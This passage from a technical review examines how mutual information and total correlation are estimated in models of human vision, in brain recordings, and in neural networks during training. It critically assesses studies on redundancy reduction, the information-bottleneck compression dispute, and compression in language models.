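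*infomeasure-rs* (2026), which validates a software library on Gaussian data, reports that KSG underestimated I from 2,000 samples even when each vector had only eight coordinates. None of these comparisons includes RBIG. *Stable Global Weighting of Flow Mixtures using Simplex Exponential Moving Average* (2026) combines RBIG with two learned flows in a density model, weighting each by its fit to held-out data, but this does not test RBIG as an estimator of T or I.

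### Matching the method to the layer

For layers of up to about five units, nearest-neighbour estimators take little compute and are hard to outperform. Singh and Póczos recommend nonparametric methods only when the variables have fewer than six dimensions in total, so for I(X;R) the input's dimensions count towards the limit too.

For wide layers with a low-dimensional shared structure, a neural critic with the subsampling checks is the best-supported choice for estimating I, but it does not directly give T, the redundancy within a layer. For T, the Gaussian copula gives a quick first estimate, and RBIG can also capture dependence that correlations miss. If the two estimates differ widely, either the dependence is far from Gaussian or errors have built up over RBIG's steps. Shuffling each unit's values separately across images helps to tell which, because the true T of the shuffled data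 is zero.

When units have heavy tails, Gaussianizing each one from its ranks is a sensible first step for any method, because it changes neither T nor I. A Gaussian copula still misses the tendency of units to be extreme together. RBIG can detect this tendency, although heavy-tailed data caused some of its larger errors.

When dependence is strong, InfoNCE becomes unusable as I approaches the logarithm of the batch size, and KSG becomes unusable as I approaches the logarithm of the number of samples. Flows with a Gaussian model have no such ceiling, but rounding alone can limit them. At a correlation of 0.999999, I is only 6.56 nats, yet single-precision arithmetic can barely distinguish that correlation from 1. Researchers who choose the noise themselves can also add more until I is small enough to measure, but they can then compare layers only at that coarser resolution.

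## Measurements along models of the retina and visual cortex

Models of early vision were among the first layered networks measured with RBIG. Many of their stages are invertible and have as many outputs as inputs, and each stage has a known Jacobian. The Jacobian formula for the change in T therefore gives a second estimate of redundancy reduction to compare with the RBIG estimate.

Vision scientists tune these models to human judgments rather than to image statistics. If such a model still removes redundancy or transmits a lot of information, that is some evidence for the efficient coding hypothesis, because nobody optimized the model to do either.

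### Six stages from the cones to the cortex

The model in Malo's 2020 study alternates linear and nonlinear stages:

| Stage | Type | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Cone responses | Linear | Three values per pixel, for long, medium and short wavelengths |
| Chromatic adaptation | Nonlinear | Each cone response divided by the response to white in that scene |
| Opponent colors | Linear | Brightness, red-green and yellow-blue values, mixed from the three cone responses |
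| Saturation | Nonlinear | Each opponent value raised to a power below 1, which compresses high values |
| Texture filters | Linear | Responses to patterns of different spatial frequency, weighted by human contrast sensitivity |
| Divisive normalization | Nonlinear | Each filter response divided by the pooled activity of related filters |

The cone responses serve as the input. Malo cut 19 million patches of 3 by 3 pixels from photographs of scenes under two calibrated lights, one like daylight and one reddish. Each patch has nine pixels with three values each, so every stage has 27 dimensions. For each measurement, he drew 500,000 patches at random and ran RBIG, and he repeated this ten times.

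To test whether the model resembles human vision, Malo used a database in which people had rated how visible various distortions are. The predicted visibility is the distance between the model's responses to the original and distorted images. On patches 0.27 degrees wide, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.38 at the cones to 0.77 after the texture filters and 0.84 after normalization. The information measurements use much smaller patches, 0.05 degrees wide, for which the same parameters give a correlation of only 0.40 at the last stage, so he measured information in a version of the model that fits human ratings less well.

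### Redundancy, calculated twice

Malo measured a total correlation of 4.1 bits per sensor at the cones, or about 111 bits for all 27 responses. Total correlation fell mostly at the two linear stages, the opponent colors and the texture filters, and hardly changed at the nonlinear stages. Both linear stages act much like principal component analysis.

Saturation could not have changed the total correlation T, because it acts on each response separately. The RBIG estimate was also almost certain to show no change, because RBIG first Gaussianizes each response, which undoes the saturation. Divisive normalization mixes responses and could have changed T, so its small effect is a real finding. The nonlinear stages still seem to help, since the complete model removes substantially more redundancy than a version without nonlinearities.

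Malo then compared RBIG with the Jacobian calculation, using noise-free responses. He grouped the patches by luminance, brightness contrast and color contrast, and calculated the reduction in T from the cones to the last stage for each group. The results of the two methods differed by 12% on average, about as much as their combined random error. They differed clearly in one case, a version of the model with a more flexible normalization, but this version removed less redundancy than the standard one according to both methods.

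The comparison supports RBIG's estimates of changes in T across 27 dimensions, but it gives weaker support for the estimates of mutual information, I. An error that is the same at both stages cancels in a change of T but would not cancel in I. Estimating I also requires running RBIG on a stacked 54-dimensional vector with added noise, and the Jacobian formula provides no check on that run.

The same kind of comparison appears in *Visual Information flow in Wilson-Cowan networks*, which replaces the final divisive normalization with a network of cortical neurons that inhibit one another. The activity x of the neurons follows

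ẋ = e − αx − W f(x),

where ẋ is the rate of change of x, e is the input after the linear filters, α sets how fast each neuron's activity decays, and W f(x) is the inhibition from the other neurons. Once the activity settles, ẋ is zero and the input is e = αx + W f(x). This gives the inverse of the stage directly, and inverting the Jacobian of that inverse gives the Jacobian of the stage.

In a small version of the model with three-pixel images, RBIG and the Jacobian calculation both showed that the network removed the most redundancy from dark, low-contrast images, which are also the most common in nature.

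The full model turns a patch of 40 by 40 pixels into 10,025 responses, so each image would need a Jacobian with about 100 million entries. The researchers therefore relied on RBIG alone, applied to subsets of 5 to 321 responses, with 25,000 samples and 600 steps. They compared T per response at the last stage with T per response at the input:

| Width of the image region (degrees) | Reduction with Wilson-Cowan interaction (%) | Reduction with divisive normalization (%) |
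|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.12 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.24 | 85 | 84 |

Adaptation and brightness saturation removed almost no redundancy, as in Malo's later study. Most of the reduction came from the stages that compute local contrast and from the oriented filters. The final interaction between neurons contributed little, probably because the earlier stages had already removed most of the redundancy it could reduce. This interaction had a larger effect in an older model with fewer stages.

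The figure of 85% needs some caution, partly because it is a fall in T per response and the number of values changes between stages. A region 0.24 degrees wide covers about 15 by 15 pixels, or 225 values, but the last stage has 321 responses for it. If T per response falls by 85%, T for the whole region therefore falls by about 79%. Errors can also add up over the 600 steps, which involve 600 entropy estimates per response. If each estimate were off by 0.001 nats in the same direction, T would be off by 0.87 bits per response. For all 10,025 responses together, the true T is infinite because 1,600 pixels determine them without noise, so the percentages describe only the chosen subsets.

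### Information about the image doubles

To measure transmitted information, Malo added Gaussian noise at 5% of each response's amplitude and estimated the mutual information between the clean cone responses and the noisy responses of one stage at a time. The last stage captured about twice as much information as equally noisy cones. He divided the gain in two ways:

| Division of the gain | Larger share | Smaller share |
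|---|---|---|
| By type of operation | Linear stages, 72% | Nonlinear stages, 28% |
| By what they process | Spatial stages, 67% | Color stages, 33% |

The spatial stages are the texture filters and divisive normalization. Their share is large considering that the patches are only three pixels wide.

The percentages depend on the order of the stages, because each gain is measured on top of the previous ones. Taken alone, for example, chromatic adaptation lowered the information below that of the cones, but when Malo removed it from the model, the later stages captured less information. The change measured at the adaptation step is therefore a poor measure of how much adaptation contributes to the result.

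The increase in information at the nonlinear stages comes from the marginal entropies, which can raise it even when T stays the same. Saturation does not change the T of the clean responses, but it spreads the many dark patches over a wider range, so the same relative noise hides fewer of the differences between them. Most filter responses lie close to zero, and divisive normalization similarly makes their distributions more even.

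Malo (2022), in *Information Flow in Biological Networks for Color Vision*, gives values for each stage in a simpler setting, with single colors instead of patches and so only three dimensions. The table shows T for the clean responses and I with 5% noise, both in bits:

| Stage | T without adaptation | I without adaptation | T with adaptation | I with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone responses | 5.71 | 5.0 | 6.26 | 5.1 |
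| Opponent colors | 3.23 | 7.7 | 2.21 | 7.6 |
| Saturated opponent colors | 3.26 | 8.6 | 2.22 | 8.6 |

With adaptation, the opponent stage removes 4.05 bits of T instead of 2.48, yet it adds slightly less information. Saturation then adds about 1 bit of information and leaves T unchanged. In both steps, the change in T poorly predicts the change in I.

CIE L\*a\*b\*, a color standard from 1976, transmitted 9.8 bits, more than the 8.7 to 8.9 bits of a statistical method designed to maximize information. Malo takes such results as support for efficient coding. They show that models based only on human judgments can be efficient under this noise rule, but also that the statistical method had not found the maximum, so its result is not an upper limit for judging the other models.

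Malo also reports that noisy cones keep about 35% of the available color information and the final stages about 65%. He estimated the available information, 14.1 bits, by adding only 0.05% noise to the cone responses. This reference value is arbitrary, because it grows without limit as the noise shrinks. It also looks too low. He reports a joint entropy of −4.97 bits for the cone responses when they are scaled to fit in a cube with sides of 10. If the noise is 0.05% of each response's standard deviation, and the responses are spread no more widely than a uniform distribution, the information must be at least 17.2 bits. RBIG may have missed some of the information, which can happen when the noise is tiny and the run stops early.

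Both main studies also link efficiency to how common an image is. In the 2020 study, the last stage transmitted more information about patches with common combinations of luminance and contrast. Malo argues that this result is not automatic, since a nonlinearity that expanded bright values instead of compressing them would favor the rare patches. But the common groups had up to 500,000 samples each and the rare ones as few as 500, and in his accuracy test on synthetic data, the same estimator's error changed greatly with sample size. Repeating the measurement with equally large groups would show how much of the link between information and frequency comes from the images rather than from the sample sizes. This is less of a problem for the Wilson-Cowan study, because its Jacobian calculation found the same pattern for T.

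### The rise depends on where the noise enters

Malo's measurements are not evidence that deeper stages of the visual system carry more information about the image, because he added noise only to the stage he was measuring. The texture filters, for example, received noise-free input. The cortical representation is a reasonable answer to his design question about sensors with a limited signal-to-noise ratio, but the measurements don't show how much information from the eye reaches the later stages.

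The noise rule also explains much of the information gained in the linear stages. Opponent colors and texture filters act much like the rotation of the two correlated Gaussian units, which gained information only because the weaker unit received less noise. The color measurements fit this explanation. For Gaussian units, the rule adds one bit of information for each bit of T removed, and the opponent stage without adaptation nearly matched this, adding 2.7 bits while removing 2.5 bits of T.

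The nonlinear gain depends on the noise as well. Saturation makes dark patches easier to tell apart only if the noise comes after it. If the noise is already in the cone responses, saturation stretches the noise along with the signal. For scenes under a single light, all the later stages of the model are invertible, so noise in the cones alone would give a flat curve:

| Where the noise enters | Information about the image from the cones to the cortex |
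|---|---|
| Only at the measured stage, at 5% of each response | Doubles in Malo's measurements |
| Only at the cones | Stays constant, because the later stages are invertible |
| At every stage, accumulating | Cannot rise, by the data processing inequality |

The last case, a model that Rodríguez and colleagues built in 2026, is closest to biology. Its signal passes from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the middle of the brain, and then to V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They fitted two noise strengths, one early and one late, to human contrast judgments and used them to set the noise at every stage.

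The model also has feedback, which converts the V1 response from frequencies back into an image and adds it to the signal entering the LGN. In the stability analysis, the network returns to its steady state as long as all the eigenvalues of a certain matrix have negative real parts. Without feedback they are all −1, and stronger feedback pushes the largest towards zero, where the network becomes unstable. Rodríguez and colleagues also reconstructed the input image from the noisy cortical responses. The error was lowest at a feedback strength of about 17 and rose sharply when the feedback was much stronger. They suggest that moderate feedback reinforces the image while averaging out noise from different moments.

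With 500,000 patches of 256 pixels, the RBIG estimates of information about the input did not rise from stage to stage, consistent with the data processing inequality, whereas Malo had found a rise. This held for both random rotations and principal components. The inequality still applies when the model has feedback. If each stage draws fresh noise at every moment, V1's current response still depends on the image only through the current signal in earlier stages.

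This is more a check on the estimator than a discovery about vision, because the true values could not have risen. It is also a weak check, since an estimator that returned half the true information at every stage would pass too.

The evidence is a single plot, for the optimal feedback strength only, and Rodríguez and colleagues call their information plots preliminary. They nevertheless state that feedback reduces the loss of information along the pathway. To support that, they would need the same curve for a network without feedback. They report reconstruction errors for different feedback strengths, but a smaller squared error does not by itself mean more mutual information. They list measuring how feedback affects transmitted information as a future experiment.

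### Total correlation and pairwise information as measures of connectivity

Neuroscientists also use information measures to study functional connectivity, or how strongly the activity of different brain regions is related. They usually compare two regions at a time. Li, Ver Steeg and Malo (2022), in *Functional Connectivity via Total Correlation*, argue that T suits this better than mutual information because T can cover any number of regions and responds more strongly when connections change.

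Their first model runs from the retina (x) through the LGN (y) to linear responses in V1 (e), and ends with divisive normalization, z = f(e). The question is whether a measure can detect changes in how the V1 neurons inhibit one another. Mutual information cannot. The normalization is invertible and no noise follows it, so I(x;z) = I(x;e) whatever the inhibition is. Total correlation can, because

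T(x,y,z) = T(x,y,e) − T(e) + T(z),

and T(z) depends on the normalization.

This is compatible with the 2020 result that normalization raises transmitted information, because the models again differ in their noise. Malo added noise after the normalization, while Li and colleagues left it out so that they could derive exact formulas. With noise in z, the mutual information would generally depend on the inhibition too.

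The formula also shows that all of T's sensitivity in this model comes from T(z), the redundancy among the V1 neurons. T's advantage therefore has little to do with communication between regions, and a researcher could measure T(z) from V1 recordings alone.

The second model of Li and colleagues has feedback and noise at every stage but no nonlinearities, so for Gaussian inputs all the responses are Gaussian, and T and I can be computed from covariance matrices. They varied the strength of the feedback and of the last connection within V1. On average, T varied by 75% of its maximum and I by 47%. Li and colleagues prefer T on the assumption that both measures have the same estimation error. This is doubtful, because T covers more responses at once and its values in bits are far larger.

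These formulas are useful for testing RBIG regardless of which measure is better. With 50,000 samples of 64-dimensional patches, RBIG's estimates followed the theoretical trends in both models, but in the first model its estimates of I were somewhat too high and its estimates of T too low. Li and colleagues needed 500 steps to estimate T after normalization. They warn that RBIG can make errors when responses form several clusters with few values in between, as they often do after divisive normalization. This may be why RBIG and the Jacobian calculation gave different results for Malo's model with the more flexible normalization.

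Li and colleagues applied RBIG to brain scans of nine people watching 1,000 short videos. They took 20 random voxels, the small volumes that a scanner records, from each of four visual areas, V1 to V4. Mutual information with V1 fell from V2 to V3 to V4, as expected in a simple chain. But total correlation per area rose from 5.1 bits for V1 and V2 to 6.1 bits for V1 to V3 and 6.6 bits for all four areas. Li and colleagues conclude that signals cannot flow only forward from area to area.

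The rise is larger than a strict chain would produce. Based on the study's values for single areas and neighbouring pairs, a chain would have a T of about 5.0 bits per area for both larger groups. But the 20 recorded voxels are a small sample of V2. Information can pass from V1 to V3 through unrecorded parts of V2, so the recorded voxels in V1 and V3 can share information that those in V2 lack. The recordings would not form a Markov chain even if the brain did, so the higher T is compatible with purely forward flow.

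## Measurements during the training of networks and the dispute over compression

The vision models have fixed parameters, but the weights of a network in training change with every update, so the information in each layer can change too. Researchers have plotted each layer's information about the target and about the input over training time, and the dispute over compression concerns the information about the input.

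### Information about the target, measured with RBIG

Laparra and colleagues applied RBIG to a network that learned from satellite data to predict air temperature at the surface and at heights of about 30 km and about 80 km. An infrared sensor recorded 8,461 spectral bands, which they reduced to 50 components with PCA. The network had layers of 20, 10 and 3 units, with sigmoid functions in the first two layers and a linear output. They trained it for 100 epochs on 80,000 samples and kept another 20,000 for testing.

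The information between the predicted and actual temperatures rose as the average error fell, in both the training and the test data. RBIG also gave information curves for the two hidden layers, which make no predictions and so have no error. The output layer gained information quickly at first and then slowly. The first hidden layer started slowly, kept gaining at a moderate rate for longer, and then levelled off. The second hidden layer's curve lay between the other two.

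A sigmoid is invertible, so the first layer's information about temperature depends only on which 20 directions of the 50-dimensional input its weights select. The rise in this layer's curve therefore means that training turned these directions towards ones that are more informative about temperature.

The layer curves show information per dimension, which makes layers of different widths hard to compare. By the data processing inequality, the output layer cannot hold more information about the temperatures than the first layer. But if all three layers held 6 bits, their curves would show 0.3, 0.6 and 2 bits per dimension. An equal gain in total information would also look almost seven times as steep in the output layer as in the first. Dividing by width may partly explain the output layer's fast start, but it does not affect when each curve levels off.

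RBIG's estimates of mutual information often had large errors in the benchmarks, so small differences between the layers would mean little. The experiment also did not measure information about the input, so it does not test whether layers compress.

### The three claims of 2017

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby started the dispute with their small tanh networks and 4,096 input patterns. They trained 50 copies with different initial weights and training samples, using stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. The layers followed similar paths in the information plane in all the copies. During the first few hundred epochs, called the fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. Their binned information about the input then fell for thousands of epochs, a period called the compression phase.

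Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness of the updates. At first, the gradients (the slopes that determine each update) were similar from batch to batch. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches became much larger than the average gradient, and the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this random movement maximizes the uncertainty that remains about the input once the layer is known, subject to keeping the training error low. They also believed that the resulting compression was largely why the networks did not overfit.

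In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested three claims: that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that compression causes good generalization, and that random updates cause compression. They concluded that none holds in general.

### Two phases and the activation function

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the 2017 result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, and the compression phase disappeared. Linear units showed no compression either. They attributed the compression to the shape of tanh, which levels off at both ends, so large inputs push the responses towards −1 or 1.

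We can calculate this effect for a single unit that multiplies a standard Gaussian input by a weight and then applies tanh or ReLU. The bins are as wide as those in the 2017 study, with a separate bin for the ReLU's zeros:

| Weight | Binned information, tanh (bits) | Binned information, ReLU (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |

At a weight of 10, the two outermost bins contain 87% of the tanh responses. The ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive responses spread over more bins as the weight grows. The weights in the 2017 networks grew considerably during training, so the binned information of a tanh unit would rise and then fall, as it does down the table. The true information is infinite in all six cases.

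Some networks do compress, so compression is not merely an artifact of binning. In the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, the true information could also rise and then fall as responses from the same class clustered together. However, a compression phase is not a general feature of training.

### Random updates as the cause

Saxe and colleagues also trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from the whole training set and so avoids the randomness of sampling batches. The information plane looked the same as before, so compression does not require random updates.

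Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby offered little evidence in 2017 that the mechanism is general. For the larger MNIST task of recognizing handwritten digits, they did not estimate the information in the layers; they checked only that the gradients became noisy, which they argued was enough for compression to occur.

They also used random movement to explain why deep networks train faster. If the number of epochs grows exponentially with the amount of compression, several layers that each compress a little need far fewer epochs than one layer that compresses a lot. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer still had little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while a network with six hidden layers had all of it at the output within 400. However, the random phase began only around epoch 350, so it can hardly explain most of what the deeper network had learned by epoch 400.

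### Compression and generalization

The 2017 paper already contained some evidence against the link between compression and generalization. When Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers mostly continued to gain information about the label during compression, but when they trained on only 5%, about 200 patterns, the layers lost a significant amount of this information. They computed it over all 4,096 patterns, so the loss means worse generalization, and they attributed the loss largely to compression.

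Saxe and colleagues examined inputs with one part that matters for the task, A, and another that does not, B. The information in a layer R then splits into two terms:

I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R|A).

The total information a hidden layer carries about the input can rise throughout training while its information about the task-irrelevant part of the input falls. In experiments, hidden layers did compress the irrelevant part, but during fitting, not in a later phase. An information plane shows only the total, so it can miss the kind of compression that would plausibly help generalization.

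Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, computed entropies with a formula from statistical physics instead of estimating them from samples. The formula applies to very wide layers whose weight matrices are random, independent of one another and without preferred directions. Computing the entropy of the ℓ-th layer requires optimizing over 4ℓ vector entries, with integrals over only one or two variables. They proved the formula for two layers with Gaussian random weights. For deeper networks, it relies on a method that physicists trust but have not proved in general.

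Ordinary training would make the weight matrices depend on one another, so Gabrié and colleagues restricted it. They wrote each matrix as a product USV, kept the random rotations U and V fixed, and trained only the diagonal matrix S. In a layer with 500 inputs and 500 units, this leaves 500 trainable weights instead of 250,000. They trained the networks without noise on synthetic data, and assumed a small amount of noise at the measured layer only when calculating the information.

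Even before training, the information behaved differently depending on the activation function. During training, the researchers found no clear relationship between compression and generalization. Sampling error cannot explain this result, because the formula needs no samples of the layer responses. But the result depends on the assumed noise, which the researchers call a somewhat arbitrary choice, and on a very unusual form of training.

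### Compression in 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger returned to the question in May 2026 with their binary networks, which need no added noise. They ran 125 experiments three times each and trained each of the 375 resulting networks for 3,000 epochs. The datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and the 4,096 patterns from 2017. In many experiments they also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

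With a few exceptions, they measured only layers narrow enough for a reliable estimate. The limit is about ten units for the three image datasets and about seven for the 2017 patterns, which have roughly 800 validation examples. An earlier study of binary networks had used 60,000 images to measure layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible responses. Its estimates were close to the ceiling of log N in the early epochs.

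Nothnagel and Geiger defined the compression factor as the drop in information from its highest value in any epoch to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by that highest value. This factor was at least 25% in a large majority of experiments. Stronger weight decay tended to increase it, most clearly on the 2017 patterns and CIFAR-10. Later layers appeared to compress less than earlier ones.

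The course of training varied considerably:

- In a network that recognized 96.8% of the MNIST digits, most of the compression took place in the first hundred epochs. The last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, which suggests that it had mostly reduced its responses to one pattern per digit.
- In a network with 83.0% accuracy on clothing, the last hidden layer first lost information and then regained it, until it had almost as much as the layer before. The last layer was then probably redundant, because it merely recoded its input.
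- In a network with 53.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the information about the input fell early in training, before most of the rise in information about the label.

In all three, the information about the input was highest in the first epoch. Random initial weights produce varied patterns in a binary network, but in a tanh network they produce small responses that fall into the same few bins. The compression factor is also positive whenever the peak comes before the end of training, even if the information rises again in the last epochs. Frequent compression in binary networks therefore does not confirm the sequence described in 2017, in which a network first fits and then compresses.

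To test the link with generalization, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated rank correlations between the information at the end of training and the validation accuracy. A negative value means that networks with more compressed layers were more accurate. The table shows results for the last hidden layer:

| Data | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 patterns | Fully connected | 0.55 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, first layer of 1,024 units | −0.76 |
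| MNIST | Fully connected, first layer of 50 units | 0.38 |
| MNIST | LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.57 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected, first layer of 1,024 units | −0.36 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected, first layer of 50 units | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with varied widths | 0.49 |

They report 19 such correlations in total, including some for earlier layers. Of the 16 that were statistically significant, 12 were positive and 4 negative. A positive correlation suggests that compression hurts, but six of the 12 are weak evidence of this. Four come from networks in which a middle layer varied from 2 to 10 units. A layer of two binary units has only four possible responses, so it limits both the information in later layers and the accuracy, whatever happens during training. The other two come from layers of eight and ten units on the 2017 patterns,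 where the estimate is unreliable. Excluding these six leaves six positive and four negative correlations.

In one group of CIFAR-10 networks, stronger weight decay steadily reduced the information, while accuracy first rose and then fell. The correlation between information and accuracy can therefore be positive or negative, depending on which decay values the researchers include. Nothnagel and Geiger's conclusion that compression has no consistent link with generalization is well supported for these small layers. A layer can lose information because it discards irrelevant detail or because it fails to learn the task, and I(X;R) alone is not enough to tell which happened.

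### Convolutional networks

Issitt, Merino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, studied three larger image classifiers: VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which add connections that skip layers. They used Imagenette2, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. A convolutional layer has channels that each apply one filter across the whole image. The researchers averaged each channel's output over all positions, divided the range of the averages into 20 bins, and estimated information from the histograms.

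In trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks, the estimated information about the label rose with depth and the estimated information about the input fell. In networks with random weights, label information was low at every depth.

The measured rise in information about the class applies to the channel averages, not to the complete layers of VGG-16, where it would violate the data processing inequality. The averages can become more informative from one layer to the next because they discard where in the image each filter responded, while the next layer still receives that information and can use it.

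The estimates between pairs of layers suggest the same conclusion. In the trained VGG-16, the value for the first two convolutional layers was about a hundred times the value for any other pair, although every later layer is also computed entirely from the one before it. The histogram formula applies to pairs of single numbers, and the description of the method doesn't explain how a whole layer or image is reduced to one number.

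To look for compression, Issitt and colleagues compared each network's information about the input before training with its value at the most accurate checkpoint, averaged over the last third of the layers. They tested all three architectures with both ReLU and tanh, three times each. The information tended to rise in ReLU networks, while it rose in some tanh networks and fell in others. The change had no clear relation to accuracy. After information about the label had levelled off, information about the input changed by close to 0 nats per epoch.

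The results for single channels are more convincing, because Issitt and colleagues also tested them by intervention. Label information became concentrated in a minority of channels during training, especially in deeper layers. In VGG-16, they removed the channels that were most informative about one class and measured the accuracy on that class. Removing channels with 5% of the total label information, typically six to eight channels, lowered accuracy by about 1.5% to 2%, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for equally many random or uninformative channels. Removing channels with 30% of the total lowered accuracy on the most affected classes by 7% to 19%, compared with 0.5% to 1% for random removal. The histogram estimates thus identify channels that matter for classification, even if the estimated values in nats are not accurate.

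Transplanting informative channels into another network of the same design, trained from a different random start, lowered that network's accuracy about as much as transplanting random channels did. A channel's usefulness therefore depends on the rest of its network.

### Language-model training as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, applied the information plane to large language models. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn to predict the next token. At each position in the text, every layer produces a vector called an embedding. Conklin and colleagues estimated the information in the embeddings as follows:

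1. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Choose 100 random reference points on the unit sphere and compute the cosine between each embedding and each point.
3. Convert the 100 cosines into probabilities that add up to 1, with more weight on nearby points. A temperature setting, which depends on the width of the layer, makes models of different widths comparable.
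4. Average the probabilities over all positions and compute the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for each group of positions that have the same label, such as the same current token, and subtract the average entropy of the groups.
6. Divide by log 100 and average over the layers.

With enough data, the difference in step 5 equals the mutual information between the label and a reference point drawn at random with these probabilities. This quantity is finite, and it cannot exceed the information in the full embedding because the draw discards detail. An embedding depends on the entire preceding text, so the current token alone does not determine it.

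However, the method is very coarse. The highest value for information about the current token in any of the open models was 0.15, or about 1 bit per layer, but identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens would take 15.6 bits.

Conklin and colleagues used the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, as the input X, and the same number of following tokens as the output Y. They call two tokens a bigram, three a trigram and four a quadgram. Most estimates use 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long.

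The measurements during training came mainly from the OLMo2 models, whose developers released many intermediate versions from training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the input and the output first rose. As the prediction error began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token stayed roughly the same. When measured with trigrams and quadgrams, information about both the input and the output fell. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model oscillated instead of compressing.

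Size alone does not determine whether a model compresses. In the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed late in training, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information. The larger model was trained on only about 7.5% as much text as the smallest OLMo2 model, which Conklin and colleagues think was too little.

(They present their findings as an extension of the 2017 result, which they describe as coming from networks trained on MNIST. It came from the 4,096 synthetic patterns.)

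### How close language models come to optimal compression

Conklin and colleagues also claim that pre-training approaches optimal compression. They measure this by the ratio I(Y;R)/I(X;R), which they call optimality, and treat 1 as the limit. They acknowledge that the true limit may be stricter, but a ratio of 1 is not a valid limit for these measurements.

The data processing inequality guarantees I(Y;R) ≤ I(X;R) only if X contains everything in the text that R depends on. Here X is one to four tokens, while R depends on all the preceding text. Suppose a text alternates between two independently chosen tokens, A and B, and the embedding R stores only the previous token. The previous token is always the same as the next one and independent of the current one, so the embedding has complete information about the next token and none about the current one. The ratio I(Y;R)/I(X;R) therefore has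 no upper limit.

Rare word sequences also push the ratio towards 1. If every sequence occurred only once in the sample, each group in step 5 would contain a single position. The preceding and following labels would then give the same average entropy, and the ratio would be exactly 1 whatever the model had learned. This could partly explain why representations look closer to optimal when the researchers use longer sequences. Conklin and colleagues report that the trigram estimates begin to settle by 5,000 samples and the quadgram estimates are noisy. Rare sequences cannot easily explain the differences between the OLMo2 models, because they all processed the same text.

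Across 47 open models from six families, the ratio for single tokens had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the current token had a correlation of −0.38 with performance, and information about the next token had no significant relation to it. The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (correlation of 0.07).

The best predictor of average performance, with a correlation of 0.76, was the information in the embeddings about whether human raters had preferred or rejected an answer. In the Llama family, this preference information was consistently higher in models trained further after pre-training, but in the Gemma family the difference was clear only in the latest generation.

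These correlations suggest that the measures may help predict performance, but they are weak evidence that compression improves it. Models in one family share much of their design and training data, so 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent observations. Better training could also change both the embeddings and the benchmark scores.

### Which results would survive a change of estimator

Different estimators have given different results for VGG-16. In 2020, *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* reported a compression phase measured with the neural critic MINE. Issitt and colleagues, using histograms, found that compression was not consistent across networks and that ReLU networks tended to do the opposite. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) applied the kernel-based entropy to VGG-16 and smaller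 networks, and in one case found no fitting phase. The studies did not use matched networks, so the estimator may not be the only cause of the disagreement. The true information about a continuous input is generally infinite in these networks, so a better estimator would not settle the matter, and claims that such a network compresses hold only for a stated noise level or bin width.

The effect of the activation function on compression is much more robust. It appeared with bins, with the kernel density estimator used by Saxe and colleagues, and in the sample-free calculation by Gabrié and colleagues. Nothnagel and Geiger also cite a study that rounded activations to 4, 8 or 32 bits during training. On the 2017 patterns, that study found compression with tanh but not with ReLU. The lack of a consistent link between compression and generalization has similarly broad support.

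Compression in the narrow binary layers should also appear with any other consistent estimator, and the curves should be nearly the same, because the true value is finite and there are enough samples to estimate it.

Accuracy alone provides a check on estimates of label information. Fano's inequality gives the least information about the label that a given accuracy requires. For ten equally common classes and 96.8% accuracy, this minimum is 3.0 of the possible 3.3 bits, and by the data processing inequality every earlier layer must contain at least as much. An estimator that reports much less for an early layer is measuring only part of the layer's response, as happens with channel averages. An accurate estimator applied to the complete layers would therefore not show the rise of label information with depth in VGG-16.

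The language-model curves have so far come from one estimator. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases with 50 reference points instead of 100 and with two other collections of text, but these checks used the same estimator. Information about the current token has a finite true value, so a neural critic trained on the full embeddings could test whether this information really falls late in training. Testing the distance to optimal compression would first require redefining X to include all the text the embedding depends on.

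## Information present in a layer and information that can be read out

Even an exact value of the mutual information I(R;Y) between a layer R and a label Y does not show whether the next layer can use that information. Applying an invertible map to R leaves I(R;Y) unchanged, however hard the map is to undo. Critics of mutual information object that this difficulty is what matters in a network, because each layer can perform only one simple operation on the previous layer's output.

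### An encrypted copy of the input

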